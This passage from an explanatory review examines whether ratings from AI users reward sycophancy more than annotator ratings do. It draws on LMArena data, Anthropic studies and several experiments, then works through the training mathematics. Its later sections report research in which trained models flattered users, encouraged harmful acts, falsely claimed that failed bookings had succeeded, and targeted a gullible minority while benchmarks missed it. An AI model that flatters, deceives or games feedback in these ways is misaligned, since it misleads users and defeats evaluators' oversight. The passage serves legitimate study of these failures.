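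Very positive answers won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. They won only 55% of the time against merely positive ones, so most of the advantage came from being positive at all rather than very positive. These percentages don't adjust for which model wrote the answer, and better models may also write more positive answers.

LMArena also fitted a statistical model that separated the effect of tone from the effects of each AI model's general quality, answer length and formatting. A positive coefficient means that a feature helps an answer win. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral tone and −0.043 for a negative tone. Answer length had a coefficient of 0.238, about eight times as large as the one for a very positive tone. If the features are on comparable scales, voters rewarded length far more than a very positive tone.

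However, an answer's tone is a poor measure of how much it flatters the user. LMArena's example of a very positive answer, about James Dean's dog, opens by calling the question delightful, but most of its enthusiasm is for the actor and his pet. An answer can also overrate a user's short story in a calm, professional voice that would count as neutral.

Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and beat negative ones 65% of the time. LMArena suggests that this happens when users ask the chatbot to insult them, with prompts such as "Roast me". If so, these votes aren't good evidence of self-verification, because someone who asks for a roast wants a joke and may think well of themselves.

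### How users rated troubling conversations with Claude

Hearts and tone don't show whether users approve of answers that could mislead them about their own lives, but a study of Claude by Sharma, McCain and colleagues came closer to showing this. They looked for the risk that a conversation could give the user false beliefs, and for the risks that the user was handing over to the assistant either moral judgments or decisions and actions that should reflect the user's own values. They call these three risks forms of disempowerment potential because they usually could not see what happened to the user afterwards.

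Flattery was prominent in two of the three. Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs through sycophantic validation, for example by confirming that a user was the victim of a conspiracy or had a grand spiritual identity. Users who handed over moral judgments often asked "am I wrong" or whether they had handled a situation correctly, and Claude gave them a firm verdict. These exchanges involve agreement and endorsement, but many of the verdicts were about someone else, such as a partner whom Claude called toxic after hearing one side of the story.

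The researchers calculated the share of positive ratings in a sample of more than 500,000 interactions with thumbs feedback, from late 2024 to late 2025. For each of the three risks, interactions with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of positive ratings than average. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it doesn't simply reflect personal conversations getting more positive ratings than technical ones.

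This is the most direct evidence that deployed users approve of exchanges in which an assistant validates them too much, but it is limited. Users rated whole conversations, so they may have been pleased with some other part, and they didn't see a more careful answer for comparison. Flattery alone is also a less likely explanation because users gave high ratings to conversations with the third risk, which mostly involves Claude writing complete messages for users to send. This needn't flatter anyone, and users may have been glad to get what they asked for.

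Users gave lower ratings when they had discovered the consequences of following an answer. In some conversations, people said they regretted sending a message Claude had written, with comments like "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs that a user had acted against their own values, or adopted a moral judgment that wasn't theirs, received positive ratings much less often than average. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs received them more often than average. People who regret following an answer can mark it down, but those who still believe a flattering falsehood don't know that anything is wrong.

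Severe cases were rare. Even the most common severe risk, which was to the user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary conversations. Ratings from these conversations therefore make up a small part of the data, unless users are unusually likely to rate them.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They invented 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to select among the answers. Selecting more strictly did not much change the rate of disempowering answers. The reward model did not favour such answers as strongly as raw thumbs feedback would suggest, but it did not reliably discourage them either.

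### Users who object to flattery and users who value it

An average rating can conceal users who want opposite things. *User Detection and Response Patterns* examined 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. It estimated that about 9.5% of the discussions expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and about 10% expressed positive ones. These percentages are rough and are weak evidence about ChatGPT users in general, because the researchers counted words in posts they had found by searching for terms related to sycophancy.

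The praise merely irritated some users, including one who complained that ChatGPT opened every technical answer by complimenting the question. Others had relied on the praise. One had been convinced that a project would succeed, then concluded that ChatGPT had only been trying to please them, lost all motivation and gave up. Until then, this user might have given every encouraging answer a thumbs-up.

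Some users tested the assistant for flattery by asking about work whose quality they already knew, proposing business ideas they knew were bad, or pretending to be someone else. These tests show that some people want accurate feedback enough to work for it, as self-assessment predicts, although wanting a successful business would also explain their effort.

Users who valued affirmation were often dealing with trauma, isolation or low self-esteem. A mental health practitioner on the forum defended GPT-4o because it told people that getting this far was already remarkable, rather than just calling them wonderful. This fits the finding that people with low self-esteem can enjoy a compliment when they think about it in concrete terms. Such praise may not be sycophancy, since reaching out for help during a severe depression can deserve it.

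Some users remained attached to GPT-4o after the April episode. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, February 2026) describes people trying to recreate the model themselves. These users weren't necessarily attached to its flattery, though, and may have missed its humour or familiarity.

Users who object to flattery may also drop out of the ratings data. About 8% of the discussions concerned custom instructions, which people wrote to make ChatGPT less flattering. One user had learned to skip the compliments and look for the content. Others switched to a competing assistant or stopped discussing personal matters with AI. If those who most dislike flattery do these things instead of pressing thumbs-down, later ratings will increasingly come from people who like it or don't mind it. No published study has measured the size of this effect.

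### Using ratings to find problems

Developers can also learn from rated conversations without rewarding whatever users approved of. In 2026, Anthropic described doing this for personal guidance. It examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, and an automated grader found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. It was 18% when users pushed back, twice the rate when they didn't.

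Anthropic then invented relationship scenarios that imitated the ways users push back. Claude wrote two answers to each scenario, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for Claude's behaviour. Users' ratings didn't decide which answer was better, but they did help with testing. Through the thumbs buttons, Anthropic had collected real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It had new models pick up those conversations partway through, which makes it harder for a model to change course.

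Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas of guidance. Anthropic changed many things between the two models and did not train a version without the new scenarios, so it can't tell how much the scenarios helped. This approach has not replaced human ratings in training. Sharma, McCain and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that human feedback still plays a central role across the field.

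One of Anthropic's test conversations resembles the short-story case. A user wanted validation for their writing and eventually asked Claude to estimate their intelligence from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an excessively flattering reply, while Claude Mythos Preview declined, saying it didn't have enough information to judge. A user hoping for a high number might have given the refusal a thumbs-down, but the scenarios were invented, so no such rating would have counted against it.

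## Studies that compare first-person and third-party ratings

Users and annotators usually rate different answers to different prompts, so comparing Meta's hearts with Anthropic's annotator data can't show whether a beginner likes a given compliment more than a stranger does. Researchers have collected both first-person and third-party ratings of AI output in at least three studies, but none was about flattery.

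### The same conversations rated twice

Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, argued that researchers should ask users as well as outsiders to evaluate language models. Their framework, HALIE, sorts measures by whether they cover the final output or the whole interaction, whether they come from the user or an outsider, and whether they concern quality or preference. Standard benchmarks used only one of the eight possible combinations, an outsider's assessment of the output's quality. When people worked with four language models on tasks such as crosswords and writing metaphors, the models that did best on standard measures did not always do best in these interactions.

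HALIE calls an evaluation first-person if it comes from the person who used the system. Someone who rates the help they got with a crossword is giving a first-person evaluation, even though the answers aren't about them. Lee and colleagues also asked users and outsiders mostly different questions. In the metaphor task, for instance, users rated their satisfaction with the output and outsiders rated how apt it was. A user and an outsider who agreed completely about a response could still rate it differently if one was asked about enjoyment and the other about accuracy.

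In *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) asked users and outside raters the same questions about the users' conversations with an AI. They paid 39 crowdworkers to hold 314 conversations with GPT-4o or a Llama model. In half of the conversations, the worker described an emotional experience of their own and the assistant tried to respond with empathy. In the other half, the worker asked about an assigned topic, such as the piano. The workers then rated their conversations on five-point scales. Three outside raters each rated 96 of the conversations, with instructions to judge as if they were the user.

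The table shows how strongly users' ratings correlated with the outsiders' average.

| What they rated | Personal conversations | Factual conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Consistency | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Similarity of the assistant's style to the user's | −0.28 | 0.01 |
| Empathy (personal) or engagingness (factual) | 0.27 | 0.14 |

Only the 0.35 was statistically significant. Because outsiders rated only 50 personal and 46 factual conversations, the difference between 0.14 and 0.35 is only about 1.1 standard errors. That is too small to show that outsiders are better at guessing what someone wants to hear about pianos than about their own life.

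The outsiders also disagreed with one another, with agreement below 0.25 (out of 1) on every question. If the ratings of any two outsiders correlated at 0.25, the average of three would have a reliability of (3 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.5. Its expected correlation with even a perfectly measured user preference would then be at most √0.5, or about 0.71, and the limit would be lower if the outsiders agreed less. Some of the mismatch between users and outsiders is therefore noise that would exist between any two people.

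The speed at which outsiders worked may also have contributed to the difference between their ratings and users' ratings. A user spent about 15 minutes holding and rating a conversation, whereas an outsider rated ten conversations in about 20 minutes. At about two minutes each, outsiders had little time to think about what a conversation of some 20 messages had been like for the user.

A low correlation also doesn't show which group gave higher ratings. Personal conversations received an average preference rating of 3.47 from users and 3.50 from outsiders. Factual conversations received 3.96 from users and 3.56 from outsiders. But the users' averages cover all 314 conversations, while outsiders rated a selection with an unusually high share of conversations in which the user had found the assistant's style unlike their own. Users tended to dislike those conversations, so their average for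 the selection was probably lower, and the gap for factual conversations may not be real.

In one of the published examples, the user said they were about to make a big move, and the assistant replied that this was exciting and asked how they felt. Third-party raters gave the conversation 3.67 for preference, while the user gave it 1. A cheerful reply can seem attentive to a reader but disappoint the person who is moving. Numaya and colleagues varied the assistant's style, not how much it flattered, so the example shows only that people don't always rate conversations about themselves more favorably than third parties do.

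### Counsellors who rated their own creations

In other research, raters had a stake because they had helped make what they rated. In *Roleplay-doh*, Louie, Nandi and colleagues (2024) asked 25 experienced counsellors to create AI patients, chatbots that imitate people seeking mental health support so that novice counsellors can practise with them. Each counsellor made one version by only describing a patient's situation, and another by also criticising the chatbot's replies. The software turned their comments into rules, such as responding to encouragement with doubt.

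The creators rated both versions. Five counsellors from among the creators then read transcripts without knowing which version they were reading. The table shows how much the added rules raised ratings on a seven-point scale, for the four questions both groups answered.

| Question | Gain according to creators | Gain according to outside counsellors |
|---|---|---|
| Is the patient authentic? | +0.80 | +0.31 |
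| Did it stay in role? | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| Is it ready to be a training partner? | +0.64 | +0.39 |
| Would you recommend it to novices? | +0.52 | +0.38 |

Creators saw a larger improvement than outsiders did on every question except whether the patient stayed in role, where both versions already scored above 6. Pride could explain this, because the creators had put more work into the version with rules. But they rated the simpler version slightly lower for authenticity than outsiders did (5.24 versus 5.32), even though they had written its scenario.

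The creators also knew which version followed their rules, as Louie and colleagues acknowledge, so they may have expected it to be better. They could compare the patient with their memory of the real case it was based on, which the outsiders couldn't do. When the researchers looked into the smaller gain, they found that outside counsellors agreed less about which patient was better and paid attention to different rules. A creator who had asked for short, guarded answers would notice them, while another counsellor might be looking for something else.

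Pride, expectation and private knowledge would also affect the beginner. The beginner might defend the story because they wrote it, but they also know that the slow opening is deliberate. The comparison is loose, though, because the counsellors rated their own work, while the beginner rates somebody else's comments on the story.

### Users who talk about their own opinions and problems

Other studies did vary how sycophantic an assistant was, but collected ratings from only one position. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, and the others had instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. The objective version was supposed to put accuracy ahead of agreement but stay respectful.

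Participants nevertheless rated this version as less respectful than the strongly sycophantic one (an average of 3.66 against 4.47 on a five-point scale). They were also less satisfied with it than with any other version, and trusted it less than the unmodified one (3.73 against 4.26).

Yet neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the unmodified model. One likely reason is that the unmodified model was already quite sycophantic, so an instruction to flatter more may not have won it much extra approval. On three benchmarks where an unbiased model would match the user's stated view about half the time, the unmodified model did so in 72% to 80% of cases. Its feedback on a text also became more positive when the user claimed to have written it, in 79.5% of the comparisons that weren't ties, compared with 80.8% for the strongly sycophantic version.

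Participants may have given the objective version low ratings for its manner as well as its disagreement, because the instructions changed both how the assistant spoke and how often it disagreed. No outsiders rated these discussions, so it is unknown whether they would have found the objective version more respectful than the participants did.

In the same paper, 198 other participants wrote emails and got feedback on their drafts, which is closer to the short-story case. The main results for this task are about the emails, not participants' opinions of the assistant. Participants added about 15 words after feedback from the objective version and 7 to 9 after feedback from the other versions, but the final emails were about equally good. The emails were about a wrong pair of headphones and a noisy neighbour, scenarios the researchers adapted from preparation materials for TOEFL, an English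 test, so participants had less to be proud of than someone who has written a story.

In the last of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 American adults each discussed a problem in their own life with three unlabelled assistants, for three turns each, and chose the one they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic assistant 54.6% of the time, well above the one-third expected by chance.

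People who chose the sycophantic assistant tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice, and people who chose the challenging assistant more often called its advice the most objective. The sycophantic assistant might have had a smaller lead if the researchers had asked which assistant gave the best advice.

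The neutral assistant in this study was also unusually unsupportive, because the researchers ran its replies through a model a second time to remove any affirming language, including encouragement that a fair-minded friend might have offered. Participants couldn't choose an ordinary assistant, so the 54.6% doesn't show that people want more validation than current products give them. Together with the ratings from the policy discussions, it fits a simpler explanation, that people miss validation when an assistant withholds it but gain little from extra validation.

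Another of the five studies followed 1,364 people for three weeks, and those with an assistant had 12 conversations each. Throughout the study, people with the sycophantic assistant found their conversations more helpful than people with the neutral or challenging one. They also felt increasingly understood. These results count against the idea that users soon tire of an agreeable assistant, which OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode might suggest. However, the assistant had no memory of earlier conversations, and the researchers chose topics in which the participant had done or was considering something unwise. Users may tire sooner of an assistant that gives the same compliment on every spreadsheet.

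### Readers of other people's conversations

In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, 877 people read a chatbot's conversations with other people. In the second and third studies, which had 586 readers in total, the chatbot was told either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Readers rated how sycophantic the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it and whether they would want to use it.

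Readers noticed flattery easily. In the second study, they rated the flattering chatbots 3.82 and the challenging ones 2.17 on a five-point measure of obsequiousness, which combines excessive flattery, eagerness to please and trying to win the user's favor. But how sycophantic a chatbot seemed overall was unrelated to whether readers wanted to use it (the correlation was −0.01 in both studies).

That zero combines opposite reactions to different parts of sycophancy. The table shows each part's correlation with readers' opinions of the chatbot, with the second study's figure before the third's.

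| How the chatbot seemed | Intention to use | Trust | Quality of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritically agreeable | 0.01, 0.07 | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.08, 0.00 |
| Obsequious | −0.18, −0.23 | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.27, −0.33 |
| Excited to talk | 0.29, 0.32 | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.26 |

Readers thought less of the chatbot when it seemed obsequious and more of it when it seemed enthusiastic, while agreement made little difference. If annotators react the same way, they might mark down praise such as "a rare new voice" as flattery but reward an assistant that sounds eager to discuss the story. An assistant trained on their ratings could then learn to sound enthusiastic without learning to be candid.

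However, these are correlations between two judgments by the same reader. Someone who already distrusts a chatbot may be quicker to call its compliments excessive, and the word "excessive" is itself a criticism. The agreeable and challenging chatbots also differed in several ways, so the figures can't show the effect of removing only the flattery.

Comparing these readers with the people who chose a sycophantic assistant for their own problems doesn't show that flattery pleases only its target. The people who chose an assistant compared three of them directly, while each reader saw one conversation. The researchers also measured a choice in one case and a correlation in the other.

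### Imagined conflicts and real ones

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* seems to offer a closer comparison because it used the same scales in two experiments. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel, imagined being the person who described it, and read an AI reply that either sided with that person or said they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people talked with a sycophantic or critical AI about a real conflict from their own past.

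| Effect of the sycophantic AI, compared with the critical one | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Sense of having been in the right (1 to 7) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Rated quality of the AI's responses (1 to 7) | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again (1 to 7) | +0.83 | +0.61 |

The first row gives differences between averages, and the other rows come from regression models. All the figures are from the 2025 preprint. The version that *Science* published in March 2026 includes a third experiment, which brings the total to 2,405 participants.

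Sycophancy seemed to work better on people with an imagined conflict than on people with a real one, but the experiments differed in much more than whose conflict it was. People with an imagined conflict read a single reply, while people with a real one had an eight-round conversation. The researchers took the imagined conflicts from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but for the real conflicts they asked people for ambiguous ones from their own lives. A reply that took the person's side was therefore probably wrong about an imagined conflict but could have been right about a real one.

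The preprint also gives the first row's effects as percentages, about 62% and 25%, from which the approximate averages can be calculated. With the sycophantic AI, people rated themselves about 5.3 out of 7 in imagined conflicts and 5.2 in their own. With the critical AI, the averages were about 3.3 and 4.2. So nearly all the difference between the experiments comes from people who heard that they were wrong, who rated themselves higher when discussing their own conduct. This could be due to self-enhancement, to their having been there and knowing facts that the AI didn't, or to the imagined conduct being worse.

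Preference data, though, records what people think of an answer rather than whether they feel they were right. In both experiments, people rated the quality of the sycophantic AI's responses about 9% higher. The gap between 0.64 and 0.46 is less than one standard error, so there is no good evidence that having a real stake made people reward sycophancy more or less.

The researchers had asked the people with imagined conflicts to put themselves in the poster's place, so they weren't onlookers either. These participants still favoured the sycophantic reply, whereas readers of the conversations in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* were no more eager to use a chatbot that seemed more sycophantic. Asking someone to imagine being the user may be enough to make them rate somewhat like one. If so, telling annotators to choose the answer they would like to receive could produce ratings that favour flattery,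 even if they don't know the person who wrote the prompt. The two papers used different conversations and measures, so this is a guess that an experiment should test.

### What else differs between users and annotators

Outside the laboratory, users and annotators differ in at least six other ways that could affect how they rate flattery. The table describes the usual case, and its last column is inference.

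| Difference | Deployed user | Hired annotator | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of intent | Knows what they meant and what they left out of the prompt | Has to guess from the prompt | The annotator may mistake fair encouragement for flattery, or fail to see that praise is unearned |
| Pay | Unpaid, and wants help | Earns money for rating | The annotator may hurry, or choose whatever seems likely to keep the job |
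| Instructions | Has none | Follows guidelines | Guidelines can favour accuracy or warmth |
| Rating format | Often sees one answer and two buttons | Usually compares two or more answers | Flattery is easier to approve of with no candid answer beside it |
| Self-selection | Decides whether to rate | Rates whatever the employer assigns | Users with strong feelings have more influence |
| Timing | May rate at once or after acting on the answer | Usually rates soon after reading | Only the user can find out that the advice was bad |

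The laboratory studies remove some of these differences. Participants who discussed their own opinions and conflicts were paid roughly $12 to $20 an hour and had to answer the researchers' questions whether or not they felt strongly. They still favoured the more validating assistants. So lack of pay and self-selection can't be the only reasons people approve of answers that validate them, although either could strengthen or weaken the effect in a real product.

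Researchers can easily equalise the rating format by showing everyone the same two answers, but instructions are harder to equalise. Numaya and colleagues told outsiders to judge as if they were the user. The two groups' written tasks were nearly the same, but only the outsiders had to imagine being someone else. Telling both groups to choose the better answer would treat them more equally, but it would also make the results less like thumbs feedback, because users who press a thumbs button get no such instruction.

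Knowledge is the hardest difference to remove because it comes with being the person the answer is about. The beginner might prefer the flattering feedback because the candid answer criticizes a plot point that the next chapter resolves, but the recorded choice would look the same as one made out of vanity. Knowledge can also work against flattery. If the beginner copied the best paragraph from another writer, they know that praise for its originality is undeserved, and the stranger doesn't.

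### An experiment that would isolate the self

A better experiment would have both the person an AI answer is about and a matched stranger rate it under the same conditions. Researchers could recruit beginning writers who have written a short story and prepare two answers about each story, one flattering and one candid, with the same length, level of detail and friendliness. The story's writer would choose between them, and so would another beginner of similar age, experience and confidence. Both would see the story and a note from its writer about what it is meant to do. They would have the same instructions, pay and time limit, and neither could skip the question.

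It is more efficient for beginners to swap stories, so that everyone serves as both author and stranger. Call two beginners A and B and their stories a and b. Let y(A, b) be 1 if A chooses the flattering answer about story b, and 0 if A chooses the candid one. The estimate from one swap is:

effect of the self = [y(A, a) + y(B, b) − y(A, b) − y(B, a)] / 2

A's general taste for flattery raises both y(A, a) and y(A, b), so it cancels out. B's taste cancels out too, as does anything that makes the flattering answer about one story especially attractive to everyone. If these influences simply add up, only the effect of the answer being about the rater's own story remains on average.

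Suppose authors choose the flattering answer 60% of the time and strangers choose it 50% of the time, a difference of ten percentage points. If the four choices in each swap are independent, researchers would need about 200 swaps, or 400 people, for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a five-point difference would take about four times as many people, far more than the 96 conversations that outsiders rated for Numaya and colleagues.

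Half of the participants should rate their own story first and half the other person's, because people who have just read criticism of their own work may rate less fairly. The researchers should ask beforehand how good each author thinks their story is. If self-verification matters, authors with a firmly low opinion of their writing should choose the flattering answer less often than authors with a high one. Editors who don't know the authors should also grade every story. Otherwise, the researchers can't tell whether authors chose the flattering answer because it was flattering or because it was correct.

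The drawback of matching is that a fellow beginner, though similar to the author in experience, may envy the praise, or identify with the author and enjoy it. Adding some strangers who have never written fiction would show whether these reactions change the result. To study agreement, the researchers would need one group of strangers who share the author's belief and another who reject it. To study endorsement, they should ask strangers whether they have ever behaved as the author did.

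None of the studies above combines these features. Numaya and colleagues came closest. They gave both groups the same conversations and questions, but didn't match the outsiders to the users or give anyone both a flattering and a candid answer to compare. Anthropic also had workers judge pairs of answers from each other's conversations, but used the results to measure data quality.

Even with the author's note, the stranger in a swap won't know everything the author knows. For praise of someone's character, researchers could avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read about themselves or someone else, as psychologists did with a stranger called Chris. Everyone would fill in a personality questionnaire and then choose between two AI-written descriptions, one flattering and one balanced. At random, half would be told that both descriptions were about them and half that both were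 about another participant. The two groups would read the same words, and neither would know more about how the descriptions were written. The method requires deceiving people about themselves, so the researchers would have to tell them the truth afterwards. It wouldn't work for a short story, because people know whether they wrote it.

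## How the two kinds of rating shape a trained model

Nobody knows how differently authors and strangers rate flattery, and finding out would take an experiment like the story swap. The effect of such a difference on a trained model is easier to work out, because the usual training methods follow fairly simple mathematics.

### From choices to rewards

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things that people judge in pairs. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, the chance that a rater prefers A is

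P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here σ is the logistic function. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. Win rates depend only on the difference in rewards, so adding the same number to every reward doesn't change them.

In the short story example, the two groups of raters could produce different rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups see the candid answer as better by 0.8, flattery aside. Flattery adds 0.2 to the flattering answer for annotators and 1.2 for users. For annotators, the candid answer leads by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so they choose it σ(0.6) = 65% of the time. For users, the flattering answer leads by 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so they choose it σ(0.4) = 60% of the time.

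The users in this example value good advice as much as the annotators do, but they pick the candid answer 40% of the time, so a reward model trained on their choices scores the flattering answer higher.

If a developer averages the two rewards, giving the users' reward weight w and the annotators' reward weight 1 − w, the flattering answer leads by 0.4w − 0.6(1 − w) = w − 0.6, so it wins once w exceeds 0.6. If the developer instead pools both groups' choices to train a single reward model, the flattering answer wins once users supply about 60% of the comparisons.

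The threshold depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on the weights. If the users' rewards were twice as large, for example because the developer had trained that reward model differently, flattery would win at a weight of only 0.43. A small weight can therefore have a large effect. Even if OpenAI published the weight of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal that helped weaken its primary reward in GPT-4o, outsiders would also need to know the scale of the rewards to judge its effect.

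### How training amplifies a preference

Shapira and colleagues write the goal of the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, as a trade-off, which in slightly different notation is to maximise

average reward − τ × KL(trained assistant, original assistant)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained assistant's probabilities have moved from the original's. The number τ sets how heavily the developer penalises such movement. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/τ), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. When there are only two possible answers, this means

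odds of flattery after training = odds before training × e^(gap/τ)

where the gap is the flattering answer's reward minus the candid one's. Suppose that the original assistant is equally likely to give either answer and the penalty is 0.1. The users' gap of 0.4 multiplies the odds of flattery by e⁴, or about 55, and makes the flattering answer about 98% likely.

| Invented example | Annotators' ratings | Users' ratings |
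|---|---|---|
| Flattering answer's reward minus the candid one's | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Raters choose the flattering answer | 35% | 60% |
| Trained assistant gives it, with a penalty of 1 | 35% | 60% |
| Trained assistant gives it, with a penalty of 0.1 | 0.2% | 98% |

With a penalty of 1, the assistant flatters as often as raters choose flattery. With a penalty of 0.1, it gives nearly everyone the majority's preferred answer, including the 40% of users who would have chosen the candid one. Under these assumptions, the 52% preference for the more agreeable answer in Community Alignment would lead an assistant trained with the 0.1 penalty to give that answer about 69% of the time.

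Near the threshold, small changes in the weights can greatly change the model's behavior. If the developer averages the rewards, raising the users' weight from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the chance of flattery from 27% to 73%. The formula describes an ideal end point that real training may never reach, so these figures show the direction and mechanism of the effect but don't predict what an actual assistant would do.

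### When sycophancy increases

A real assistant can answer a prompt in countless ways, and Shapira and colleagues' analysis covers this general case. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the belief. For a given prompt, training changes the probability of an endorsing answer by

Cov(A, e^(r/τ)) / Z

Both the covariance and Z, the average of e^(r/τ), are calculated over the original assistant's answers. The covariance is positive if the endorsing answers have a higher average e^(r/τ) than the correcting ones. In the short-story example, where A marks the flattering answer and r is the users' reward, the covariance is 13.4 and Z is 27.8, so the chance of flattery rises by 13.4/27.8, or about 0.48, from 50% to 98%.

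If the original assistant never endorses a false belief, the covariance is zero and training has nothing to amplify. But even a low initial rate may be enough. With the users' gap of 0.4 and a penalty of 0.1, training would raise the rate at which an assistant flatters the beginner from 1% to about 36%.

When training is weak, sycophancy increases if endorsing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones, which Shapira and colleagues call a positive mean reward gap. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this gap equals the average log-odds that raters prefer an endorsing answer to a correcting one.

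Raters can prefer flattery in most comparisons and still produce a negative gap. Suppose that 80% of the flattering answers are mild and beat the candid answer 65% of the time, while the other 20% are gushing and win only 1% of the time. Flattery wins 52% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.42 because the gushing answers lose so badly. With a penalty of 5, which lets training change the model only slightly, flattery would become slightly less common. With a penalty of 0.1, training would nearly eliminate the gushing answers and make the mild ones over 99% likely. A developer who checked only the average rewards would miss the rise in mild flattery.

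Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models trained on human comparisons. They used factual questions to which a user had added a suggestion or an objection. For each prompt, they used instructions to produce 64 answers that sided with the user and 64 that put accuracy first. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the reward models gave a higher average reward to the answers that sided with the user.

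They then had a different assistant write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and reduced it on the others.

The 30% to 40% estimate is less certain than the pattern. As Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, the instructions may have made the agreeing answers more encouraging as well as more agreeable, and a reward model may score encouraging answers higher. Some prompts also fit the definition of a false belief poorly, such as one that asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

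Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that assistants will be more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers. They reason that raters favour their own beliefs, and that a prompt is more likely to contain its writer's beliefs than a separate rater's. They did not test this, and their reasoning explains agreement better than praise, since an author who prefers to hear that their story is good may be enjoying the praise rather than defending a belief.

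### Learning whom to flatter

The calculations so far treat users as one group, but an assistant that can tell users apart could flatter only the ones who reward it. Suppose that 2% of users have the taste for flattery described in the example and the other 98% judge as the annotators do. If the assistant can't tell the two groups apart from their messages, the average gap is −0.58 and the trained assistant almost never flatters. If it can, it flatters the 2% almost every time and hardly ever flatters anyone else. Only about 2.2% of all answers would then be flattering, so the problem would be hard to see in an overall average.

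Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that this can happen with simulated users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on conversations in which other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations and trained the model on those with especially good or bad ratings. They used a training method that learns from single answers, as a developer with thumbs feedback would have to.

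The study used four settings. In the first, people told a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire, such as using drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. In the second, people asked political questions that revealed their opinions. In the third, people wanted advice on trying something harmful for the first time. In the fourth, the assistant tried to book a ticket and failed, but the user couldn't see the error.

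The model had been trained to behave safely and at first mostly did, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot therapist encouraged drug use and violence, an extreme form of endorsement. The political assistant agreed strongly with any opinion. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. This worked because users lacked information, and it had nothing to do with flattery.

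In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated users reward appropriate advice, while a minority, described as gullible or dependent on the therapist, rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful encouragement and treat the rest properly. The exact description of the minority did not matter, and the model also targeted these users when it was not told they were gullible.

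Standard tests mostly did not detect the change. Training often did not change scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores matched the original model's. In the short-story example, an assistant could give candid feedback on every benchmark story and still tell an anxious beginner that they are a rare new voice.

Ratings from hired annotators make such targeting harder. Williams and colleagues point out that the model generally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. They make an exception for annotators who converse with the model themselves, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, because those annotators' messages reveal something about them.

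Annotators still have shared weaknesses. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training models on annotators' feedback led the models to mislead the annotators about factual and coding questions. That study used real people, so it also makes the simulated results more credible.

The main limitation is that the researchers decided which behaviour the simulated users would reward. The experiment shows that a model can find and exploit such users, but it doesn't measure how many exist. Williams and colleagues call their simulation of the advice setting unrealistic, because users who did the harmful thing had a good experience and then rated the assistant generously. They repeated the training with Google's Gemma 2 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version, and harmful behaviour increased in those models too. But all the models they trained are far less capable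 than current assistants.

Meta's later experiment with hearts involved real users but did not test whether the assistant treated vulnerable people differently. It also gave developers a way to predict ratings. Han and colleagues compared ten versions of the assistant that had not been trained on hearts and found a correlation of 0.95 between the predicted and actual changes in the rate of hearts. This shows that a reward model can capture what users approve of on average, but not that the approval is good for them.

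### Letting outsiders overrule users

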